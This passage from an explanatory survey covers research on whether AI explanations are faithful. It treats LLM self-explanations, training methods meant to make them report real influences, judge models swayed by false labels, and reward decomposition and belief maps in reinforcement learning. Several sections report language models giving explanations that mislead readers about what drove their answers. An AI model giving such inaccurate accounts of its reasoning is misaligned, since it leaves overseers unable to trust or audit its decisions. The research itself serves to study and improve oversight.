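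Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The rate was highest for the smallest model and about 7% for leading models. The researchers found little sign that the models were mainly concealing social bias. In the income task, for example, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race changed. Users can't tell which explanations are misleading, and the researchers caution that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases.

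### Does better prediction show inside knowledge?

An explanation could help a predictor even if it contains no information available only to the model being explained. If it cites chest pain as the reason for a diagnosis, a predictor learns to give chest pain more weight, regardless of who wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This second model had the question and the answer but no access to the first model's computation.

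| Family of the model being explained | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with an outside model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every model family, even against explanations from stronger models. Part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which do not write one, also had an advantage. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

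An outsider's explanation provided most of the benefit in every family, and the model's own explanation added only about 5% to 12% of the total. Morris and colleagues found a much larger advantage for people over their observers, although the study's measure was different.

The remaining advantage does not have to come from introspection. Suppose a model gives unusual weight to age when it diagnoses heart disease. It might mention age whenever it explains a diagnosis, even someone else's, because it has learned to associate age with heart disease. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than an outsider's would, without drawing on any record of how it reached them. Asking the model to explain the same answer as if a stranger had given it would help to distinguish this from introspection.

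Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. This is too strong as a general claim, because the network can use internal results it computed for earlier tokens. The experiment with outside models also gives some evidence that useful private information reaches the explanation.

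Their criticism of the tests is harder to answer. Language models can change their answers when someone removes a comma or changes the spacing, so a wrong prediction may mean that the model is unstable rather than that the explanation is false. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision it is supposed to describe. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by running two models repeatedly on the same questions, but this does not measure sensitivity to wording.

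*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a general standard of evidence. The paper is about language models that explain people's decisions, but its argument also applies to models that explain their own. Wang imagines a two-part system in which one part predicts a choice and the other receives the prediction and writes a plausible reason for it. If that system would pass a test, passing the test cannot show that a model has found the source of the decision. Under Wang's standard, researchers should state exactly what an explanation is supposed to identify, such as the information a person attended to, and then run an experiment that the two-part system would fail.

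Swapping explanations between model families partly meets this standard, because the outside model is such a narrator. Its explanations did slightly worse than the model's own, which is good evidence that self-explanations contain something specific to the model that gave the answer. The result is much weaker evidence that they describe the computation, because the experiment measured predictions about similar cases and did not examine the network.

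Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to evaluate. A doctor can compare a stated reason for a diagnosis with the patient's test results, and the reason may be sound even if it played no part in the model's choice. An auditor can't rely on the explanation to find out whether the model used the patient's race.

### Training a model to name what changed its answer

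If models have useful information about their decisions but often omit it, training might encourage them to report it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this with two 8-billion-parameter models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). In one example, they ask a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer that Jordan wanted to help. If they insert the word "secretly", it might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

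The model received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed its answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model could not do well by always mentioning the inserted word or never mentioning it.

Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between a word's influence and whether the model mentioned it. For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen 3. If the errors are evenly split, a correlation of 0.54 means that the model correctly mentioned or omitted the word in about 77% of cases. The improvement carried over to question sets not used in training. They also report correlations of 0.66 and 0.61 for hints such as a teacher's opinion, but the paper gives identical figures for a different training method, so one set may be a mistake.

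Another method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became much better at this, but still failed to mention the influence in their explanations. Detecting an influence and disclosing it therefore seem to require separate training.

Training on one kind of influence hardly transferred to another. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints about other people's opinions, and Qwen did not show even that much transfer. Explanations also became shorter, which made them less likely to mention something irrelevant but gave the reader less to examine. The reward depended on one inserted word, not on whether the rest of the explanation was true.

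The labels may also have gone out of date, because the researchers recorded before training which words changed each model's answers and did not update these records as the model changed. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels. A separate model might learn from the same labels which words tend to change answers, so only a comparison with such a model could show whether the trained explanations draw on the original model's access to its own processing.

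### Rewarding decisions that depend on the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained for a different property. Their assistant follows a conversation among several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It might speak to correct a wrong deadline, for example. It writes its reasoning first, and the researchers wanted that reasoning to affect the decision. They used the reward

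r = c × (1 + 0.3d)

where c is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and d is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would change the decision. A correct decision that depended on the full reasoning therefore earned 1.3, and other correct decisions earned 1.

The training did not make the reasoning more faithful by any of the researchers' tests, and even the dependence it rewarded did not increase. The trained model's decisions were no better than the untrained model's once the researchers allowed for variation between training runs. The explanations did name the correct kind of problem in the conversation more often, in 47% of cases compared with 38% before training. That makes them better descriptions of the conversation, but it doesn't show that the problem they name made the assistant speak.

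A control experiment suggests the problem was that the reward mostly measured whether the model had a normal passage of reasoning, and only slightly what the passage said. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more of them. Without its usual reasoning, the model tended to speak at almost every opportunity. For the same reason, tests that simply cut reasoning short can exaggerate its influence.

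The untrained model's reasoning did contribute to its decisions, though. Before the model began to reason, its internal activity predicted its decision hardly better than the text of the conversation did (0.66 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). By the end of the reasoning, the score for internal activity was 0.98. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning also brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did. Mendi and Bent conclude that the content of the reasoning has a modest effect. They also trained a version to decide immediately, which made better decisions than the version that reasoned but produced no reasoning for an auditor to read.

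Foutter and colleagues had more success with a reward for consistency. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and plots a path, and a second model called Pinocchio checks whether these steps are consistent with each other. Consistency improved by 4% and 18% over two other training methods, which is unsurprising because they rewarded it. A more informative result is that the car responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model did in scenes edited to contain rare events. However, consistency is only weak evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

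Designers can also control what a model sees and writes before it decides. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied language models used as judges to compare two summaries of a document. Labels stating whether a summary came from a language model or an older program influenced both the verdicts and the explanations, even when the labels were false. The researchers then made the judge write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, before it stated a preference. It could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base its scores on them alone. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. The procedure prevents a judge from inventing its evidence after the verdict, but a label it sees before writing could still influence which passages it quotes.

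## How does splitting the reward into parts explain a choice?

An engineer could not tell from an action value of 0.76 whether the delivery robot expected a penalty, a crowd or a locked door on the stairs route. The robot's designers wrote one reward term for deliveries and another for stairs, but the training procedure added the two together before the robot learned from them. Reward decomposition keeps the terms separate. The agent learns an action value for each term, so an engineer can see how much each one contributed to a choice.

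### One action value for each kind of reward

Researchers split rewards into parts before they used the technique for explanation. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a version in which several sub-agents, each with its own reward, send their values for every possible action to an arbitrator that picks the action with the largest sum. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses separate values to speed up learning, because each kind of reward typically depends on only some features of the state and is easier to predict than the total.

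Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned the idea into a method of explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). In a racing game, for example, separate values for progress and crashes would show whether a car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. They write the reward as a sum over named types, where c stands for one type:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

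For each type the agent learns a component value, Q_c(s, a), which is an action value that counts only reward of that type. The component values add up to the ordinary action value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. For the delivery robot at the junction, the values would be:

| Action | Deliveries | Stairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.76 |
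| Left | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

The argument for calling this explanation faithful is that it consists of the numbers the robot adds up to decide. If an engineer overwrote −0.10 with −0.01, the total for straight on would rise to 0.85 and the robot would stop turning left. Changing the Frogger explainer's sentences would not change the frog's moves. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer decomposition to saliency maps for this reason, since the agent learns the component values during training, whereas an engineer makes a saliency map afterwards. The argument does not apply to an agent that chooses its actions with a separate policy network.

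Splitting the reward resolves part of the ambiguity in the value 0.76. A robot that expects the stairs penalty has a value of 0.86 for deliveries and −0.10 for stairs. A robot that expects a crowd and a robot that expects a locked door both have 0.76 for deliveries and 0 for stairs, so the split doesn't distinguish them. They differ in when and whether they expect to deliver, but an engineer could see this only by recording expected times or future states.

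### From a row of differences to a short explanation

To explain why an agent preferred action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the component values of one from those of the other. They call the result a reward difference explanation:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for the choice and a negative one is a reason against it. For the robot's left turn, the differences are −0.02 for deliveries and +0.10 for stairs.

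The subtraction matters because a large component value can be irrelevant to a choice. Deliveries account for most of the value of both routes, but they contribute almost equally to each, so the much smaller stairs component decides the matter. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a measure for agents whose actions vary continuously, such as the force applied at a robot's joint:

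influence of component i = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here ∇Q is the slope of the total value as the action changes slightly, ∇Q₋ᵢ is the same slope with component i left out, and λ is a fixed step size. Because the components sum to the total value, the difference between the two slopes is the slope of component i. A component that does not change when the action changes slightly has no influence, however large it is.

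MacGlashan and colleagues tracked this measure through one run of a simulated two-legged walker. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points, once when the walker was in danger of falling into a pit and once when it could no longer move forward and stood still.

A complete list of differences can be too long to use. The reward for OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2*, for example, had more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose a robot prefers a long route to a short one, with these differences between them:

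| Type of reward | Long route minus short route |
|---|---|
| Falls | +4 |
| Collisions | +3 |
| Dirt | +1 |
| Time | −5 |
| Battery | −1 |
| Total | +2 |

The explanation takes four steps to work out:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the long route. Time and battery come to 6.
2. Add advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed 6. Falls alone give 4, and falls with collisions give 7, so these two are the critical advantages.
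3. Drop the smaller of the two, collisions, which leaves 4.
4. Find the fewest disadvantages that exceed 4. Time is enough, at 5, so it is the critical drawback.

The robot took the long route because it expected fewer falls and collisions, despite the extra time. Mentioning the extra time shows why both advantages are needed, since it would outweigh the lower risk of falls alone. If the preferred action is better on every type of reward, there are no drawbacks to outweigh, so the lists of advantages and drawbacks are both empty.

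The short version can leave out a reason that matters as much as one it includes. If the difference for dirt were also +3, falls and dirt together would outweigh the disadvantages just as well as falls and collisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties with a fixed ordering of the reward types, so the explanation would mention collisions and omit dirt only because collisions come first in that ordering.

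### How separate values can contradict each other

The agent has to learn its component values, and some ways of learning them produce misleading explanations. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare HRA, the method of van Seijen and colleagues, with drSARSA, which follows Russell and Zimdars, and drQ, which they adapted from an algorithm for teams of agents. All three methods correct each component value after every step, much as Q-learning corrects a total. They differ in which action they assume in the new state, s′, when calculating the correction's target. In the table, r_c is the reward of type c just received.

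| Method | Target for type c | Next action assumed |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′) | The best one for type c alone |
| drSARSA | r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a_next) | The one the agent takes next in training, which may be a random trial |
| drQ | r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) | The one with the highest total over all types, a⁺ |

HRA's choice fails in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. The game ends when the agent reaches a treasure, and γ is 0.99. In one cell the agent is directly below a treasure worth 15, so moving up earns 15. Moving right hits the wall and leaves the agent in place, where it could still move up on the next step. The treasure component of moving right is therefore 0.99 × 15, or 14.85. Based on the treasure component alone, the agent would move up.

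But HRA also has a gold component, whose value is calculated as if the agent will collect the gold, worth 10, after hitting the wall. The treasure component's value is calculated as if the agent will go straight to the treasure. The agent can't do both on the next step, yet HRA adds the two values. The agent then chooses to hit the wall if the gold component exceeds 0.15, as it would even if the gold were 400 steps away. Hitting the wall leaves the agent in the same cell with the same values, so it keeps hitting the wall until time runs out, without collecting the gold or the treasure.

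*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that HRA overestimates values whenever different actions are best for different components, because it adds up the best outcome for each component instead of finding the best sum that a single course of action can achieve. In the paper's example, an agent can stay put or pursue one of two goals, worth r₁ and r₂. Each component's value for staying put is calculated as if the agent will pursue that component's goal on the next step, so the total includes both rewards. The agent stays put forever if the discount factor γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which for goals of equal worth means any γ above one half.

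HRA's explanation, "It hit the wall because it counts on getting the gold", is faithful to the last step of the computation. The gold component was part of the sum, and without it the agent would have moved up. But the explanation fails as a guide to behaviour, because anyone who heard it would expect the agent to set off towards the gold, which it never does. Juozapaitis and colleagues used the components to diagnose the fault, which would not have shown in the totals alone.

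With drSARSA, the error comes from exploration. During training, an agent makes some random moves to learn what they do, and drSARSA includes the results in its values. For a robot trained beside a cliff, these values may account for falls that only random moves would cause, even though the robot stops making random moves after training. Reducing exploration does not solve the problem, because an explanation compares the chosen action with rejected ones, and the agent has to try the rejected ones to learn their values.

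### What the convergence proof covers

drQ avoids both errors because every component assumes the same next action, and that action is the one the trained agent would take. In the Cliffworld cell, the gold component of hitting the wall is then zero, since the agent would move up next and end the game. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's component values converge with probability 1 to the correct values for the optimal policy. Their theorem requires the agent to keep updating every action in every state without end, with learning rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum.

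Standard proofs for Q-learning rely on each update reducing the error by a fixed proportion on average. Early in training, updates to a drQ component may not do this, because the action with the highest total is still changing. The researchers showed that they do after a finite number of steps. The theorem also refers to a single optimal policy. If two policies earn the same total from different mixtures of reward, the correct component values depend on which one the agent follows.

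The proof applies only to tables of values. In a neural network, changing one value alters others, so the guarantee does not hold. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the methods with networks in Cliffworld and compared the learned values with exact ones. The errors of drQ and drSARSA fell almost to zero, while those of HRA stayed large. However, each network was a single linear layer that received only the agent's position, so it differed little from a table.

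Larger networks do produce impossible component values. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft safely, HRA predicted huge positive totals for types of reward that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. MacGlashan and colleagues used a rule that assumes the same next action for every component, but the predicted crash penalty still wavered above and below zero once the agent could land. They corrected this by forcing the predictions to stay negative, which did not affect how well the agent learned.

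### Finding the reward that does the work

In a typical example from Juozapaitis and colleagues, a lander fired its main engine near the ground, and the minimal sufficient explanation for that choice listed speed and distance from the landing pad. Most people would instead say that the lander was trying to avoid a crash. Speed and distance are shaping rewards, extra terms that designers add to guide learning. The penalty of 100 for crashing and the bonus of 100 for landing had hardly any effect on the agent's decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different learning algorithm. In their experiments, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training.

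The designers presumably rewarded slow descent because it prevents crashes, so the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. They would predict different behaviour if a slow descent were dangerous, for example over ground that was about to give way. An engineer who believed the lander was trying to avoid a crash would expect it to adapt.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested a diagnosis by changing the reward. On a course with obstacles, their walker often learned to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the walker predicted almost no forward progress. They suspected that the penalty was deterring attempts to walk, so they started it at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it to full strength during training. Over ten runs, these walkers made significantly more early progress than walkers with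 a constant penalty.

That experiment required retraining because its result can't be predicted from component values, which describe what the agent expects under its current policy. If the delivery robot's designers dropped the stairs penalty, subtracting the stairs component would give the robot's new preference at this junction, but not the values it would have after retraining, when it might use stairs everywhere else in the building.

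### What people learn from reward bars

Researchers usually display component values as a bar chart for each action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such charts with 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it made 14 decisions about which of several objects to attack. They predicted each choice before seeing it. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars for six types of reward, and one saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

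People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar benefit from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The bars also revealed a fault that was not apparent from watching the game. They showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly forces, even for actions that attacked enemies, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no alternative. The bars accurately showed the agent's estimates, but the estimates were wrong. The agent had learned with a version of drSARSA, so its values reflected its random attacks on friendly forces during training. All eight participants who noticed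 this excessive caution had seen reward bars. One wrote that the agent seemed afraid of meeting a map full of friendly forts.

Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions, though. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to another, and no group improved during the session. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. Some participants complained of too much information, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The answer depended on how the agent took its own health into account, which the bars did not show.

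Septon and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's priorities instead of its next move. They ran one study with driving agents (127 participants after screening) and another with Pac-Man agents (159). Participants saw moments from an agent's play, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, they said which the agent valued more or whether it was indifferent between them.

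Reward bars improved the answers in both studies, whichever way the researchers had chosen the moments (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a fairly small difference. The share of correct comparisons for this agent was:

| Moments shown | With reward bars | Without reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 55% | 26% |
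| Chosen at random | 44% | 18% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. People with reward bars did better than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos without them, but were no more confident or satisfied.

The studies provide limited evidence about faithfulness. The agents learned with HRA's update rule, so their component values may have included rewards that the agents would never collect. Septon and colleagues checked that this did not harm performance in the driving game, but that does not show the component values were correct. For Pac-Man, they decided the right answers by examining the agents' action values and behaviour over several games. The bars also displayed action values, so participants who read them correctly had a good chance of agreeing with the researchers even if the values were poor forecasts. The researchers suggest that reward decomposition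 may have been too well suited to the task. The bars were also not the only difference between the groups, because people without bars watched short videos while people with bars saw still pictures.

### Each part still comes from a network

A neural network may have produced the delivery robot's component values. Splitting the reward shows how those values are added together at the end, but not how they were computed.

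Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) respond in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* by making the agent predict events as well as reward. Designers choose features that people can understand, such as a safe landing or the damage each type of soldier will do to each base. One network predicts how much of each feature will follow from an action, and a second network calculates the action's value from those predictions alone, so the agent cannot form a preference without using them. Reward decomposition is a special case in which the features are the types of reward and the second network adds them up.

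If the second network does something more complicated than adding, the differences between two actions no longer sum to the preference. Lin and colleagues therefore give each difference a weight, and call an explanation sound if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ wᵢΔᵢ

where Δᵢ is the difference in the prediction for feature i. They obtain the weights by a method called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one, and averages how steeply the action value responds to each feature along the way.

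The resulting agents performed as well as standard ones in Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. In a strategy game called Tug of War, a version with 17 features won nearly every match. By the end of training, the predictions differed only slightly from the results of simulated runs. Like drQ, the method has been proven to converge only when its values are stored in a table.

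Some of the explanations revealed mistakes by the agent. When the cart was near the right-hand end of its track, the agent pushed it left, and the explanation cited the cart's position. In the mirror-image situation, with the cart near the left-hand end, the agent again pushed left, and the explanation cited the angle of the pole. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left-hand end was. In Tug of War, the agent lost a base because it barely defended the lower half of the map against a large attack, although it had the money for a stronger defence. The explanation showed that the agent expected more benefit from saving for an attack in the upper half. Lin and colleagues found that it had never lost to such an attack in training. Simulating the game from that point would have shown the defeat, but not the expectation that led to it.

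Soundness is a weaker property than the word suggests, because it only requires the contributions to add up to the preference. Suppose the second network multiplies two predictions, and both are 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rejected one. The preference is 1, and integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each prediction. Yet setting either prediction for the chosen action to 0 would remove the whole preference. Joint effects caused the same problem for lenders' notices to rejected applicants. The predictions also still come from a network that nobody has explained.

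Another response is to find which parts of the agent's input each component depends on. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first tried saliency maps for the component values. Their agent played Gopher, a game in which a farmer protects carrots by filling holes and hitting a gopher. The map for hole-filling highlighted the scoreboard, and the researchers dismissed this as confusing an effect with a cause. They then trained one mask for each type of reward to keep only the parts of the picture needed to predict that reward. The training discouraged masks that overlapped or kept too much of the picture.

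To test the masks, Lu and colleagues checked how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked picture as from the full one. It did so 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% in Pac-Man. In about a third of Pac-Man decisions, then, the masks either hid something the agent used or produced a picture too unfamiliar for it to handle normally. A version without the restrictions on size and overlap scored 88% for Pac-Man, but its masks hid hardly anything.

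Lu and colleagues also trained the system to ignore the scoreboard, because they held that the score could not affect the agent's choices. Atrey and colleagues' experiments with Amidar suggest that it can, since changing the displayed score affected how well the agent played. If an agent did rely on the score, masks trained to ignore it would hide this. Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter design, in which the agent chooses from the masked picture alone. This agent scored about 20 in Pac-Man, compared with 28 for the one that saw everything.

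### Someone has to name the parts

Decomposition also needs a list of reward types, which is not always available. Lin and colleagues accept that asking people to supply meaningful features is controversial, but argue that the effort is often reasonable and that the alternative is a picture whose meaning viewers must guess. The list often exists already. In all eight standard environments that MacGlashan and colleagues tested, the code already computed the reward as a sum of separate terms.

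*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split the reward. The model rewrites the reward code to return a separate amount for each meaningful part, and other language models check and debug the result. Kim and colleagues tested the system on a controller that pumps water between four tanks to keep two of them at set levels. The controller's reward was already a sum of three terms, one for the error in each of the two tanks and one for abrupt changes in pumping, so splitting it required little analysis. They measured how reliably the system matched questions to tools (97.5% with its best settings) and how often it could write alternative control policies, but reported no test of whether it split rewards correctly.

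The system also applies the new code after training, by simulating what the controller will do and adding up each part of the reward separately. The engineer doesn't have to retrain the agent, but the explanation loses the main argument for its faithfulness, because the controller never added those numbers together to choose an action. The numbers only predict how much of each part of the reward its behaviour will earn.

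A computer can check that the parts sum to the original reward, but many different lists of parts would pass that check. If the designers of the robot with two routes had combined falls and collisions under "safety", its minimal sufficient explanation would contain one advantage, worth 7, instead of two. If they had divided falls into falls on stairs and falls on ramps, worth 2 each, it would contain three. In each case, the robot would take the same route for the same total. A part's name can also overstate what the robot has learned. The delivery robot's penalty applies whenever it steps onto a staircase. If an engineer labelled that component "risk of falling", the robot would seem to have estimated a risk, when it had only learned that touching stairs is penalised.

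Turning the bars into sentences can introduce further errors. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a robot arm to pick up cubes instead of bowls in a preferred order of colours, with one reward component for shape and another for colour. They had the arm choose between whole actions, such as picking up the object at a certain point, because a small movement to the left could begin a reach for any of several objects. ChatGPT then answered questions about the component values.

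In the researchers' sample prompt, the chosen cube had a shape value of 0.516 and a rival cube had 0.426, but the prompt gave the difference as −0.09 instead of +0.09. A language model using this figure would produce an explanation that shape counted against the choice. Anyone with the component values could detect this error by redoing the subtraction, a check that the Frogger explainer's remarks don't allow.

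## What can be recorded during training without changing the agent?

Reward decomposition changes what an agent learns, which an engineer may not want if her agent already learns well. She could instead train it as usual and keep a separate record of what it learns from. The agent never uses this record, so the record can't harm its performance. How well the record explains the agent's choices therefore depends on how closely it matches the numbers the agent uses to make them.

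### A map of the future behind each value

Yau and colleagues argued that nobody can recover an agent's expected future from a single value, so they propose recording that future while the agent learns. Their belief map, H(s, a), has an entry for every state-action pair in the environment. Each entry estimates how often the agent will take that action in that state after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted.

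After each step, Q-learning corrects an action value, and a matching rule corrects the map:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a⁺) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, a⁺ is the action with the highest action value in s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the old estimate. The rules differ only in what they add after a step. The rule for Q adds the reward r, while the rule for H adds 1(s, a), a list with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else, so H counts visits instead of reward.

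The three delivery robots that valued going straight on at 0.76 would have different belief maps for that action. All three maps contain a 1 for the step onto the stairs, which the robot takes at once. The robot that learned the stairs penalty has 0.86 for delivering the parcel. The robot that expects a crowd has 0.76 for the delivery and entries for the places where it expects to wait. The robot that expects a locked door also has 0.76 for the delivery, but with an entry for standing at the locked door.

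An engineer can also subtract one action's map from another's to see which future states account for the agent's preference between the two. Yau and colleagues did this for a taxi agent and found that its second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

### Why the map matches the values

Let R(x, b) be the reward for taking action b in state x. Yau and colleagues proved that, at every stage of training,

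Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b)

where the sum covers every state x and action b. For the robot with the stairs penalty, this gives 1 × (−0.10) + 0.86 × 1 = 0.76.

The proof works by induction:

1. Before training, every action value and every entry in the map is zero, so the two sides are equal.
2. Suppose the two sides are equal after some number of updates. The next update keeps a share 1 − α of the old map, then adds α times the 1 for the current step and α times the discounted map for the next action. Multiplying by the rewards turns the old map into the old action value, the 1 into the reward r, and the next map into the next action's value. The result is exactly what the Q-learning rule produces, so the two sides are still equal.

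With α = 0.1, for example, the robot's first delivery raises both the value of handing over a parcel and the map's entry for that action from 0 to 0.1.

Equality alone would be weak evidence, because different maps can produce the same value. The delivery robot gains or loses reward at only two places, so a map with the wrong route between them could still pass the check. The update rule gives a stronger guarantee, because in a table that starts at zero, each action value is a weighted sum of the rewards the agent has received. The map adds up the same weights according to where the agent was and what it did, so it is an exact record of the experience behind the value, even if that experience is out of date. If the robot learned its values when a crowd gathered every day, the crowd would stay on its map until further training removed it.

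The proof requires that the agent store its values in a table, that the values and the map both start at zero, and that the reward depend only on the current state and action. Blackjack breaks the last condition, because the result of stopping depends on the dealer's cards. The researchers therefore added four states, for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. If the map starts with random entries, it only approaches the correct answer as training continues.

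The first step of the proof fails for neural networks because they start with random weights. Setting their initial outputs to zero would not repair the proof, because its second step assumes that an update changes only one entry. For agents that use deep networks, Yau and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the map. For the taxi, the resulting comparisons between actions were similar to those from tables, but fuzzier. They warn that a map from a network could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and then to make a harmful correction or hold the wrong party accountable.

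Belief maps are also large. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 action values, and a full map has 3,000 entries for each, or 9 million in total. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best on small problems. They suggest that larger agents could record concepts instead of states, so that the explanation of a chess move might mention a knight that will later be pinned.

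### What a cautious blackjack player expected

A blackjack experiment shows what a belief map can add to a simulation. Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored experience. They gave each agent a hand of 7 against a dealer showing 5 and looked at what it expected after drawing a card. They also simulated how each agent would play.

The poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust than the other agent's. A loss scores −1, so each extra 0.1 on that entry lowers the value of drawing by 0.1. This exaggerated risk made the agent stop drawing cards too early. An engineer with the map would have reason to examine the stored experience, whereas one who had only simulated the cautious play might suspect a fault in the reward. The paper presents the comparison as coloured grids for a single hand, so it shows that expectations and simulations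 can differ, but not how often or by how much.

Such a difference doesn't always mean that the agent is wrong. In a game where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, repeated simulations from one starting position always followed the same path, but the belief map spread over many possible states. Yau and colleagues think this happened because the agent could not observe its exact position. They had divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 boxes, and two starts in the same box can lead to different futures, so a spread-out map was reasonable given what the agent could observe.

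The researchers say the agent intends these expected outcomes. "Intends" is misleading for some of them, because a map also includes outcomes that lower an action's value, such as going bust. An engineer has to multiply each entry by its reward to find out whether it raised or lowered that value.

### One model for each source of reward

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) keep a record for each source of reward instead of each future state. Alabdulkarim and colleagues first described the method in a 2022 preprint. Upol Ehsan, who led the work on the Frogger explainer, is an author of the revised version. The researchers wanted to provide explanations for people who cannot change the agent, without weakening the agent.

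They train a separate model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward, such as a goal or a staircase. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but never choose its actions. Each one follows a modified version of the Q-learning rule:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 1 count as equally strong influences.

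Suppose the agent goes down and a user asks why it didn't go up. The system answers in four steps:

1. It simulates the route that the agent will take.
2. It forces the agent to go up, then lets it continue by its own policy, and records that route too.
3. It averages each predictor's output along each route.
4. It picks the sources whose averages clearly differ and puts them into a sentence template.

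The resulting explanation might be "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The designers supply phrases such as "fall down stairs" when they write the reward.

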